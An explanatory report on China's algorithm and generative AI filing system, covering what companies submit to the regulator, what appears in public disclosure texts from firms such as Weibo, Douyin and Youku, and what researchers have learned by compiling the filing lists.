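# How much China's algorithm filings tell the public, and what critics say about them

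## What must companies file, and which parts does the public see?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, keeps a record of algorithms and generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Companies must supply the information for this record through a procedure called filing (beian, 备案). The CAC then issues a filing number and adds the algorithm or service to a public list. For algorithms, the company also writes a disclosure text (公示内容), a short public explanation of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

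The filing system began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which videos, posts or products a user sees. It later expanded to cover synthetic content and chatbots. The regulator does not publish most of what companies submit. Researchers in China and abroad have used the published part to study the country's AI industry, and several have complained about how little it explains.

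### Who must file, and why there are two tracks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued the original rules, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them into English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The rules cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions.

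Providers of such services have to file only if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase. The legal researcher Liu (2025) points out in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that companies have to borrow a definition from a separate regulation on security assessments. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people to act. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), who compared the Chinese system with a British one in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, write that in practice every public-facing AI service in China has to file.

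Rules on synthetic content followed on 10 January 2023. The lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that these rules cover generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people, and require filings from companies that provide technical support as well as those that serve users directly. One model can therefore appear twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a consumer service and once as technical support for business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

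The third set of rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023 and governs generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

Article 17 of these measures requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 rules, and the measures added no new filing procedure. Bit Wise found from policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 that regulators nonetheless built a second procedure alongside the first. The lawyers call this a "dual registration system". Companies usually begin with the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. Those with public-facing generative products then go through the generative-service filing, in which officials test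 the model, sometimes over several rounds, and can withhold a filing number until the company has adjusted the model. Pi and colleagues note that the offline part of this process has no explicit legal basis.

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, prepares its documents, runs its own assessment and provides test accounts. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national CAC reviews the documents and the model again before issuing a number.

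Scholars disagree about whether these requirements amount to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned filing into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The text of the 2022 rules suggests that algorithm filing is closer to registration, since Article 24 lets a provider file up to ten working days after its service has begun. Generative services, however, undergo testing before launch, which supports Sheehan's view.

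A lighter procedure, registration (dengji, 登记), covers applications that call a model someone else has already filed. Local CAC offices handle it, and the Guangzhou guide exempts these applicants from submitting a security assessment report.

### How many services are on record

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the latest figures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October alone. The filings included three services that run on phones and one built for humanlike interaction.

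| Date | Generative services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), which reproduced the CAC's announcement. Since the end of 2024, filings have roughly quadrupled, while registrations, which require the least paperwork, have risen ninefold. The CAC publishes only completed applications, so the totals leave out those that were unsuccessful or abandoned.

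Algorithm filings are counted separately from generative services. Liu reports 940 synthetic-content algorithms by April 2024, and Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms of all types by November 2025. Adding either number to the generative-service total would count many products twice, since a chatbot typically goes through both filing processes.

### What the 2022 rules require companies to publish

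Article 16 contains the main duty to explain, which requires providers to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publicise its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism in a "suitable manner" (适当方式). This duty applies to every provider, including those that don't have to file. But the article sets no minimum level of detail, so a company could satisfy its wording with a few general sentences.

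Under Article 24, providers that have to file must give the regulator their name, form of service, field of application, algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the "content intended to be publicized". So each company drafts its own disclosure text. It must report any later change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing a service.

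Article 25 gives the CAC and its provincial offices thirty working days to act on a filing. If the documents are complete, they must accept the filing, issue a number and publish it; if not, they must refuse and explain why. Completeness is the only test in the article. The Chinese text requires officials to "carry out publicity" (进行公示) but doesn't specify which parts of the filing they must make public, so a bare list would seem to meet the requirement.

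Under Article 26, a company must then show its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. This is probably the most useful of the four provisions for ordinary users, because they can reach the information from the product without knowing about the CAC's website.

Article 29, by contrast, requires people and bodies that take part in assessing, supervising or inspecting an algorithm to keep confidential any personal information and commercial secrets they learn. It does not mark any field of the filing as secret or expressly allow companies to leave something out of a disclosure text. Companies hardly need that permission, since Article 16 requires them to disclose so little.

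Penalties for breaching Articles 16, 24 or 26 begin with a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. Officials can suspend updates to a company's service and fine it only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. The fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. App stores put more pressure on companies. Pi and colleagues report that some have removed non-compliant apps and now require a filing number for new listings. This gives companies a reason to obtain a number, but no particular reason to write a better explanation.

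According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, companies must publicise an algorithm's basic principles, operating mechanism, application scenarios and purpose. Companies decide how much detail to give on each of these topics, so Liu is partly right to criticise the rules for letting them choose what to publish.

### What the regulator receives

The best early evidence on the forms is the CAC's February 2022 user manual for the filing system. Two English-language analyses of the manual appeared that year, after the CAC had published its first batch of thirty algorithms and news reports had suggested that technology companies were handing over their secrets.

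Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through the manual screen by screen. A company enters its name, registration number, address, licence and monthly active users. It describes the product, how people access it and whether they must register under their real names, and then describes each function in under 500 characters. For the algorithm, it gives the name, type, launch date, version number and field of application, and uploads the security self-assessment and the planned disclosure text. On another screen, it enters a description of up to 200 characters and answers questions about whether the input includes biometric or identity data. The manual also lists sections on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and safeguards, but shows no screenshots of them.

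Sheehan and Du (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found no sign that companies had to hand over source code or give the government direct access to their algorithms.

The two accounts differ on whether companies must disclose their training data in an algorithm filing. Sheehan and Du describe a requirement to name each open-source and self-built dataset used in training, along with its source. Pekingnology describes the same fields but says they are optional, so a company can leave the whole part blank. Pekingnology's account is more specific, and the two are compatible if the form has a space for dataset names but accepts a blank. The question remains unsettled for algorithm filings but is clearer for generative services, since the Guangzhou guide lists training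 data among the information that applicants supply. Neither Sheehan and Du nor Pekingnology found dataset names in the public record, so the answer doesn't change what the public sees.

In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only guess at what the self-assessment contained. Pi and colleagues later examined the CAC's seven templates for it, each for a different type of algorithm. All seven cover risk mitigation and the protection of users' rights. Those for recommendation, search and ranking add safeguards for content diversity. The template for dispatch algorithms has a section on evaluating decisions, and the two for generative AI cover model and data security. Anyone can read the blank templates, but the CAC does not publish the completed reports.

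Companies must submit more for a generative-service filing. The Guangzhou guide lists a service agreement, a privacy policy, rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also lists two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation and one without, so officials can compare what the model produces on its own with what users will see.

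The table below puts these accounts together.

| Information | Algorithm filing | Generative-service filing | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business licence; identity papers of the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name of the algorithm or model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product and main purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes for algorithms |
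| Monthly active users, personalisation controls, protections for minors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names and sources of training datasets | Field on the form; possibly optional | Yes | No |
| Architecture, logic and risk controls | Yes | Yes | Only what the company puts in a disclosure text |
| Security self-assessment | Yes | Yes, in a longer form | No |
| Disclosure text | Yes | Through the accompanying algorithm filing | Yes |
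| Annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions | No | Yes | No |
| Test accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Filing number | The CAC issues it | The CAC issues it | Yes |

Pi and colleagues list fewer public items: the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, the main purpose and the filing number. These are the fields of the filing list. They leave out the explanations of principle and mechanism in the disclosure texts, which Sheehan and Du found on single pages with six short headings. The public record is therefore somewhat fuller than Pi and colleagues suggest, at least where companies have written something informative.

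The newer track, for generative services, requires companies to tell regulators more than algorithm filing does, but to publish less. For algorithm filing, the Guangzhou guide tells companies to publish both their filing number and an explanation of the algorithm's mechanism. Its passage on generative services mentions only the number and the official list. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires live applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, but not an explanation of how the model works. Readers who want an explanation have to find the product's separate algorithm filing, if there is one.

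### How the public can look things up

Accounts of public access conflict. Pi and colleagues write that no dedicated web interface lets users search or filter the filings, and that the CAC releases them in batches as Word documents, which users must download and compile. Liu writes that the public can look up an algorithm in the filing system, see its category, number and responsible company, and read about its basic principles.

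Liu's account is more accurate for individual algorithms. Liu's reference to the system dates from June 2024, and Sheehan and Du had already accessed the first thirty disclosure texts through its web page in 2022. Pi and colleagues' description fits the batches of lists, and their complaint holds for research on the whole body of filings, because sorting through thousands of algorithms is a different task from looking up a known one.

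People used to have to look outside the algorithm filing site for generative AI filings. Provincial CAC offices announced new ones on their WeChat accounts, and the national CAC compiled them in a notice from time to time. Someone checking a chatbot in 2024 might have had to search both the filing site and these announcements.

On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced its algorithm filing system with a single system for generative AI, algorithms, synthetic content and blockchain services. One stated purpose is to make online filing and searches easier for companies and the public, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Users can search by company name, filing name or filing number, according to ITHome's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026), although that detail comes from a summary labelled as AI-generated.

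So Pi and colleagues' statement that there is no searchable interface is out of date. All three search terms suit someone who already knows which company or product to look for. Neither the CAC's announcement nor ITHome's summary mentions filters by type or date, or bulk downloads.

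## What does a published explanation reveal about an algorithm?

Some disclosure texts are far more informative than others. Four examples give an idea of the range: those covering trending topics on Weibo, a microblogging platform; video recommendations on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese sister app to TikTok; recommendations and search on Youku, a video streaming site owned by ByteDance's rival Alibaba; and file screening on Aliyun Drive, Alibaba's online storage service.

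The Weibo and Douyin texts come from the public part of the CAC's filing system. Youku and Aliyun Drive publish theirs as service pages, *优酷算法推荐服务公示* and *阿里云盘算法服务说明*. Both pages carry filing numbers, but their wording may differ from the versions the CAC holds. Youku has evidently revised its page since its first filing in 2022, because the page now also covers an assistant built on a large language model.

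Readers can judge these texts by how much they add to what anyone could guess from using the app or read in the filing list. The first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), already gives a one-line purpose for each of its thirty algorithms.

### Two trending lists

Weibo's line in that list tells readers that the company ranks hot topics using data on what people search for, discuss and pass on. The disclosure text adds some arithmetic. As Sheehan and Du translate it, Weibo adds together "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient":

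score = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction coefficient

The three inputs are easy to guess. The fact that interaction multiplies the total is slightly more informative, because a multiplier can cancel out a large lead in searches. But Weibo doesn't give the coefficient's value, and without it readers can't use the formula to work out which topic should come first. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

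| Topic | Search | Discussion | Dissemination | Total | Coefficient | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 1.0 | 140 |
| B, with less interaction | 60 | 50 | 50 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 |
| B, with more interaction | 60 | 50 | 50 | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |

Topic A ranks above topic B if B's coefficient is 0.8 and below it if B's coefficient is 1.0, with the order changing at 0.875. So a reader who knows all six popularity figures may still be unable to work out the ranking. The coefficient affects the order only if it differs between topics, because a single value for every topic would leave B ahead. A reader would therefore need to know how Weibo sets the coefficient for each topic.

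In *从公共镜像到算法商品*, a study of trending lists on Chinese platforms, Wu and Wang (2025) argue that hidden parameters and technical complexity leave room for manipulation. A Weibo user who suspects that someone has pushed a topic down the list can't use the published formula to check, because a low coefficient would explain any low position.

Youku describes its own list of popular searches much more exactly. It counts searches by all its users, ranks the terms by their total for the previous calendar day, and shows the top thirty. It also produces separate lists for films, television series and animation. Outsiders don't have the search counts, but they can check whether the main list has thirty entries and whether it changes more than once a day. Youku can probably be this open because a list of popular films matters less to advertisers and censors than Weibo's list of what the country is talking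 about.

### How Douyin and Youku choose videos

Pekingnology translated Douyin's disclosure text in full. Much of it would be familiar to anyone who has used a video app. Douyin records what users click, watch, like, comment on, share and dislike, then uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely they are to interact with a given video. Most of those signals already appear in the one-line entry in the filing list. According to the disclosure text, Douyin also uses information about the user's device and location, and tracks searches, downloads and purchases.

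The most specific passage describes what Douyin calls "interest exploration". The company presents this as a remedy for the "information cocoon", the Chinese term for a feed that only repeats a person's existing tastes. Douyin reserves part of each set of recommendations for categories the user has seldom watched, and adds a random item each time. An outsider might have guessed that Douyin mixes in some variety, but not these two methods.

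Douyin does not disclose what portion of the videos it shows come from unfamiliar categories. If somebody watches 200 videos in an evening, 1 per cent would mean two such videos and 20 per cent would mean forty. Both would fit the published description, but only the second would make much difference to what the person sees.

Douyin is even vaguer about what happens after the prediction and before content appears on screen, when it applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms". Scattering means spacing out similar items. Intervention could mean anything from deleting duplicates to having an editor promote a news story, and Douyin doesn't explain who intervenes or why. This matters more because the same filing also covers ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, and another video app, Xigua. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is just as brief in the filing list, where it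 says it ranks its top news stories using "intervention strategies" (干预策略).

Youku's explanation of its recommendations is shorter but has some useful details. The company uses gender, age and region along with viewing and search history, and predicts the preferences of groups of users. It then sends those groups recommendations and commercial messages, both on Youku and in other companies' apps. Youku also tells users which settings menu to open to manage personalised content.

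For search, Youku names two retrieval methods. The first is an inverted index, which works like the index of a book and finds videos whose text matches the words in the query. The second is vector matching, in which a neural network turns queries and videos into lists of numbers and the system looks for videos whose numbers are close to the query's. This can find a relevant video even if it shares no words with the query. Youku then applies a model that checks relevance and spreads out similar results.

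Both methods are standard, so a search engineer would probably have guessed them, though an ordinary viewer would not. Knowing their names may not help the viewer much. It is more useful to know that Youku takes a person's past use of the site into account, so two people who type the same words may see different results.

The fullest of Youku's five explanations covers the assistant. One language model turns a casual request into a structured query, Youku's ordinary search engine looks up matching programmes, and a second language model writes the reply in the voice of a character. Youku filters requests before they reach the models. It also checks the replies because, it explains, the models' output is partly random. Youku doesn't name the model on which it built both language models, but a reader can follow the whole process.

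### What happens to a flagged file

People keep private files on Aliyun Drive. In its published explanation, the company states that it screens text, images, audio and video when users upload, store or share them. Customers might not have assumed that screening covers stored files as well as shared ones. The company looks for content including pornography, gambling, violence, fraud, defamation and "feudal superstition".

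Aliyun Drive's account of its method is less helpful. It lists deep learning, knowledge graphs, time-series models and combined models, which together produce a confidence grade for each risk. Aliyun Drive says it takes "different" measures for different grades but doesn't describe any of them. A customer can't tell from this whether Aliyun Drive will delete a file, block a link to it or report its owner, or how to challenge a mistake.

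Youku's text on content screening is almost the same as Aliyun Drive's, including the list of models and most of the prohibited categories. But Youku adds that its algorithm alone decides cases graded high-confidence, while staff review those graded low-confidence. Aliyun Drive leaves this out, although people who store family photographs or medical records online have more reason to care whether an employee might open them.

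### Shared wording

Alibaba's businesses presumably share lawyers and drafts, so it is no surprise that two of them use similar wording. The similarity between Youku and Douyin is more interesting because their owners compete. Both explain in one sentence how their recommendations respond to users in real time:

| Youku's Chinese | Literal translation | Douyin, in Pekingnology's translation |
|---|---|---|
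| 根据用户使用产品过程中的浏览行为 | according to users' browsing behaviour while using the product | "according to the browsing behavior of users in their process of using the product" |
| 对推送模型进行实时反馈 | gives real-time feedback to the push model | "provide real-time feedback to the recommendation model" |
| 不断调整优化推送结果 | constantly adjusts and optimises the push results | "continuously adjust and optimize the recommendation results" |

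All three parts match, though a translation can't prove that the Chinese wording is identical. The main difference is that Youku writes "push" where Douyin has "recommendation". Two other Alibaba businesses, the ticket seller Damai (in *大麦算法原理及信息处理情况说明*) and the live-shopping app Diantao (in *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*), use Youku's sentence with "recommendation" (推荐) in place of "push" (推送). One company may have copied another, or they may all have adapted the same draft. Either way, the sentence describes almost any modern recommendation system, so users learn nothing specific about Youku or Douyin from it.

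Some of the shared vocabulary comes from the government. Article 12 of the 2022 rules encourages companies to use tactics such as "scattering interventions", and "scattering" (打散) appears in the texts of Youku, Damai and Diantao and in the translation of Douyin's. Some text also appears to have been copied carelessly. Youku describes its video search as retrieving "goods and services" (商品和服务), which would make more sense on a shopping site.

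Standard wording can still be informative. Damai and Youku both disclose that they target groups of users in other companies' apps, which is useful to know about each company. Nobody appears to have compared the thousands of disclosure texts systematically, so the charge that they are boilerplate rests on examples such as these, which show that companies reuse language but not how often.

### What critics make of the texts

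Sheehan and Du looked at the first thirty filings and found the descriptions "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". They gave Weibo's formula as an example, writing that it might well be accurate but that somebody who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed it. The criticism is fair to Weibo's text, where the only detail that isn't obvious is one multiplication sign, but too harsh for Douyin's, which was in the same batch and disclosed the random items. Youku's exact rule for its popular searches is another exception, although the company may have written it later.

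Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, came to a similar view in August 2022. She told the BBC that the published information looked "surface level" and that she saw no sign that companies had uploaded the algorithms themselves, according to Computing's *Chinese tech giants share algorithms with the Government*. She was more positive about the list itself, telling McGregor (2022), in *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*, that she knew of no other country with a comparable public list.

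Liu blames this on the 2022 rules, which let companies choose what to publish. Liu argues that disclosure is therefore only formal, and that the published information is sparse and hard to use. People then can't tell whether an algorithm affects their interests, or by how much, which leaves them distrustful and slow to defend their rights. Liu also thinks that companies withhold information because they see their algorithms as a competitive advantage.

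Liu argues from the rules and does not analyse any disclosure texts, but the four examples largely support the diagnosis. All four cover the topics in Article 16 in some form, but their depth varies, and the law has little to do with that. Youku and Aliyun Drive have the same parent company, perform the same kind of screening and use nearly the same words, yet only Youku tells users when a human gets involved. No rule required it to do so.

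### How much does secrecy explain?

Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, defended the thin public record in 2022. He told Bloomberg that companies had given the CAC information "much more detailed than what was published", and that some of it involved business secrets that couldn't be released (story carried by the Taipei Times, 2022). On his account, a vague disclosure text doesn't mean that the regulator has equally little information.

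The CAC receives more than it publishes, but in the same story Zhai described what it requires as "only basic information" and said it could ask for more if it investigates a company. If most of a filing is basic, trade secrets can justify withholding particular parts but not most of it, so it makes sense to consider those parts separately.

The case for secrecy is strongest for numbers such as Weibo's coefficient, which competitors could copy and marketers could use to find the cheapest way of getting a topic into the trending list. The Chinese government also has an interest in protecting this technology. According to Computing, the government restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology in 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. Wu and Wang's concern about hidden parameters is a reason for more disclosure, but Weibo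 could address part of it by explaining what raises or lowers the coefficient, without giving the values.

Secrecy is a poor reason for a company to leave out the categories of data it uses. Douyin already discloses that it uses device and location information, and Youku discloses that it uses age and gender, apparently without giving away anything valuable. Aliyun Drive writes only that it trained its screening model on "a large amount of sample data". It could say whether that data included customers' own files and still not name any datasets.

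Companies can also disclose known risks. Douyin names one, the information cocoon, and describes what it does in response. A company could likewise acknowledge that its screening sometimes flags harmless files, which rivals would already know. But detailed accounts of weaknesses could help people evade the screening.

Test results are perhaps the most useful information missing from the four texts. Customers could learn from an overall error rate how often Aliyun Drive's screening wrongly flags a file, but they couldn't use it to build a copy of the model. Publishing results for each type of content would need more care, because people could see from a low detection rate which type was likely to get past the screening. Sheehan and Du compare the Chinese filings with model cards, short documents that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed for describing AI models. Most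 model cards report basic performance figures, and they generally compare how well a model works for different groups of people. Developers can evidently publish some results without giving away their technology, though they might still withhold bad ones to avoid embarrassment.

Sheehan and Du also point out that, secrecy aside, even the developers of a deep learning model can't easily explain why it makes a particular prediction. They cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language when they met CAC officials. This limits what any short text could explain about Douyin's model, but Douyin can still measure what the model does, such as how many unfamiliar videos it shows.

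Douyin's later disclosure also weakens the trade-secret defence. In March 2025 it published the principles of its recommendation algorithm and explained how it predicts what users will do, as TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported. Douyin was still competing for the same viewers then, so at least part of what it had left out was probably never much of a secret, though some of it may have been more sensitive in 2022.

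## What can researchers learn from the lists as a whole?

A single row in a filing list contains very little information, but the CAC publishes the same few details about every filer, so researchers can combine thousands of rows in a spreadsheet and count them. They can then learn things that no company would put in its own disclosure text, such as when chatbots began to outnumber recommendation algorithms or which provinces attract the most filings.

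Pi and colleagues argue that a register can show what an industry looks like even when its individual records are poor. They accept that entries are often vague and don't suggest that anyone could audit an algorithm from them, but they say that the entries together let regulators follow trends and outsiders study the market. They note that Europe has no register of private companies' AI systems that would allow this.

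### Turning the lists into data

For *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China compiled every record of a synthetic-content algorithm or generative AI service published up to April 2025. She counted 3,739 "generative algorithmic tools", with 3,234 from the older track and 505 from the newer one. The term covers anything from DeepSeek's language model to a program that makes product pictures for online shops. She also published the spreadsheet so that others could correct it and build on it.

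Most of the columns came from the CAC: the filing number, approval date, name of the tool, company, province, a brief description if there is one, whether the tool is for businesses or consumers, and the app or website that contains it. Schaefer added the sector, any ties to the state, any well-known parent company, and a link to the source document. Several of her most interesting findings depend on the columns she added, which are less reliable than the CAC's.

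To fill in the sector, she had DeepSeek assign one label to each tool and then checked 500 of the labels herself. She reports that it did "fairly well" but gives no error rate. The labels are good enough to support her broad finding that about 55 per cent of the tools were either general-purpose or for making images, sound and video, but they are less suited to close comparisons. Education had 222 tools and health 203, a gap of 19, and even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 37 mislabelled tools across the dataset.

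Schaefer identified state ties by running batch queries on government databases, and she warns that the results contain errors. Her report also has arithmetic mistakes. It gives a total of 75 tools for China's three state telecoms companies, but its separate figures for the three add up to 85. She calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

Two later datasets run to November 2025. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian's analysis for ChinaTalk, uses more than 6,000 records of generative AI. Qian built part of that collection on Trivium's, so agreement between Qian's data and Trivium's is weaker confirmation than it looks.

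### Who files, where and when

The clearest pattern is geographical. In Trivium China's data, five places account for nearly 80 per cent of the tools: Beijing (1,060), Guangdong (735), Shanghai (616), Zhejiang (381) and Jiangsu (186). Qian finds that the same five places account for more than 80 per cent of models developed and deployed.

However, the list gives the province where a company filed, and local governments pay companies to file. According to Qian, dozens of cities in these five places offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A company with offices in two cities would have good reason to file in the one with the larger reward, and some companies may file products they would not otherwise have launched. The concentration is probably real, since these places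 also have the most money and engineers, but the subsidies make it hard to tell how much of it reflects where people do the work.

About 22 per cent of the tools Schaefer analysed, or 834, belong to organisations with ties to the state. She includes state-owned companies, research institutes, state media and firms in which a government fund holds a small stake, but counts Huawei and ByteDance as private. This broad definition probably exaggerates the state's share of ownership, so her finding that private companies dominate is fairly safe. Qian reaches the same conclusion and uses it to dispute the idea that Beijing is directing a single national race for advanced AI.

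Ownership is a poor guide to who a tool serves, though. In the small region of Ningxia, Schaefer found a chatbot that counts as private because a company owns it, but it uses government data to answer questions about social security and housing funds.

Pi and colleagues find that 76 per cent of entities had a single entry and conclude that most participants are small. That conclusion doesn't follow, because large companies can also have few entries. A large bank with one chatbot has one entry, a subsidiary of Alibaba might also have one, and DeepSeek had only two.

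They also found that generative AI accounts for about 87 per cent of entries. Services offered directly to users made up 67.3 per cent and technical support for other businesses another 20 per cent. Almost all the growth since mid-2023 came from these two categories. But these are shares of entries, so a recommendation algorithm that chooses videos for much of the country counts the same as a chatbot with very few users.

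Researchers can also learn from the dates. Qian noticed a jump in newly deployed applications about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and a jump in newly developed models about six months after the release. Officials usually take two to three months to review an application and two to five months to review a model, so the timing fits reports that companies rushed to use DeepSeek's model or compete with it.

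Pi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's first filing appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the release that made it famous. Anyone reading the lists that summer could have learned that the company existed and had a model, but would have had no reason to pick it out from the other names.

### Why the totals differ

| | Trivium China | Pi and colleagues | Qian |
|---|---|---|---|
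| Latest records | April 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Total | 3,739 | 5,822 | More than 6,000 |
| Synthetic-content algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendation, search and other older types | No | Yes | No |
| Generative-service track | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

The three totals fit together quite well, although they look inconsistent. Pi and colleagues sort their entries into the seven categories of the older track, which suggests that they left out the newer one. Their generative share comes to about 5,080 entries. At the start of that November, the newer track had 611 filed services and 306 registered applications, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). Adding all three numbers gives roughly 6,000, which is close to Qian's figure.

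Schaefer's total is smaller mostly because it is older. She estimated that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 tools a month, which would bring her count to between 5,500 and 5,800 by November. All of these figures go out of date quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that the newer track had reached 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025, and both numbers have risen a great deal since.

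Subsidiaries affect the company rankings more than the totals. Trivium China groups them under their parents, which puts Alibaba first with 66 tools and Tencent second with 52. Pi and colleagues put Tencent first with 33, and Alibaba isn't in their top five, although fifth place had only 14 entries. They seem to have counted each registered company separately. Schaefer found 2,353 company names and rounded down to about 2,000 to allow for subsidiaries, but she calls that a guess.

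The choice of track can change the count for a single company just as much. China Mobile has 41 tools in Schaefer's data, which combine both tracks, while Qian counts three China Mobile models on the newer track.

Duplicates also inflate Schaefer's count. She expects "a few", but there may be hundreds, since many products go through both tracks. If all 505 of her newer records also had an older filing, the count would fall to at most 3,234 separate tools, about 14 per cent below her headline figure.

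### What the lists leave out

Schaefer asks readers to imagine having "a definitive list of all public-facing generative algorithms" in the United States, and suggests that China has one. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* goes further and calls the registry a "live census". Unlike a census, which tries to count even those unwilling to respond, the CAC's lists contain only those who completed the filing form.

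The lists therefore omit companies that gave up or are still waiting. One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies can't really fail the generative-service procedure, only keep trying, and some may keep trying for a long time without leaving a public trace. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that the country had 305 large models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Even if none of those 60 had filed, more than a hundred others would be unaccounted for.

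Many systems don't have to be on the lists. Qian mentions tools that companies use internally, unpublished research such as military work, and services that Chinese companies run overseas. The lists also omit software that a developer builds for a single business client, so they understate how much of the industry sells to other businesses.

Some services should have filed and didn't. In 2025, the Shanghai authorities took down about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents in a campaign whose targets included unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that regulators dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant products nationally in about two months. Neither figure separates unfiled products from products that broke other rules, such as those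 on deepfakes and labelling, so researchers can't use them to estimate how many services are missing from the lists. But the CAC evidently doesn't assume that everyone has complied. Its next campaign, which began in April 2026, included checks on whether large models had completed registration, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

The lists are also a poor record of change. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, as do all versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Qian warns that the lists therefore don't show the most intense competition of 2025. Changes must be reported, but the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed entry in September and October 2026. Its totals are also cumulative, so they may still include a product that closed last year. Schaefer describes her 3,739 tools as "operating", but she counted approvals.

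The coverage of the lists has changed. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple's. Seven is a small number, but anyone comparing foreign companies' share of the lists before and after that date would need to allow for these additions.

Researchers can learn even less from the lists about how good these models are. Of Schaefer's records, 971 include the words "large model" (大模型). She suspects that most are lightly adjusted copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama, which seems plausible, but she can't confirm it from the lists. The newer track separates companies that develop a model from those that only call someone else's. But Qian explains that "development" includes both training a model from scratch and adjusting an open-source one, so the distinction doesn't show which models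 are copies.

Schaefer tries to get around this by looking for companies that offer their tools to other businesses, on the theory that serious developers sell access to their technology. This narrows the field to 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. This is a sensible first filter, but it reflects what a company sells in China more than what it can build. Canva, a design firm, is the only foreign company she identified that passes the test, which excludes Amazon and Samsung.

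The number of filings doesn't help identify the most innovative AI companies either. DeepSeek had three in Schaefer's data, while NetEase, a games and internet company that she doesn't consider especially innovative in AI, had 37.

Companies tell the CAC how many monthly active users they have, but it chooses not to publish the numbers. The lists also have no column for errors, complaints or penalties. A researcher can therefore count 203 health tools but can't tell which of them patients use or whether any has given dangerous advice.

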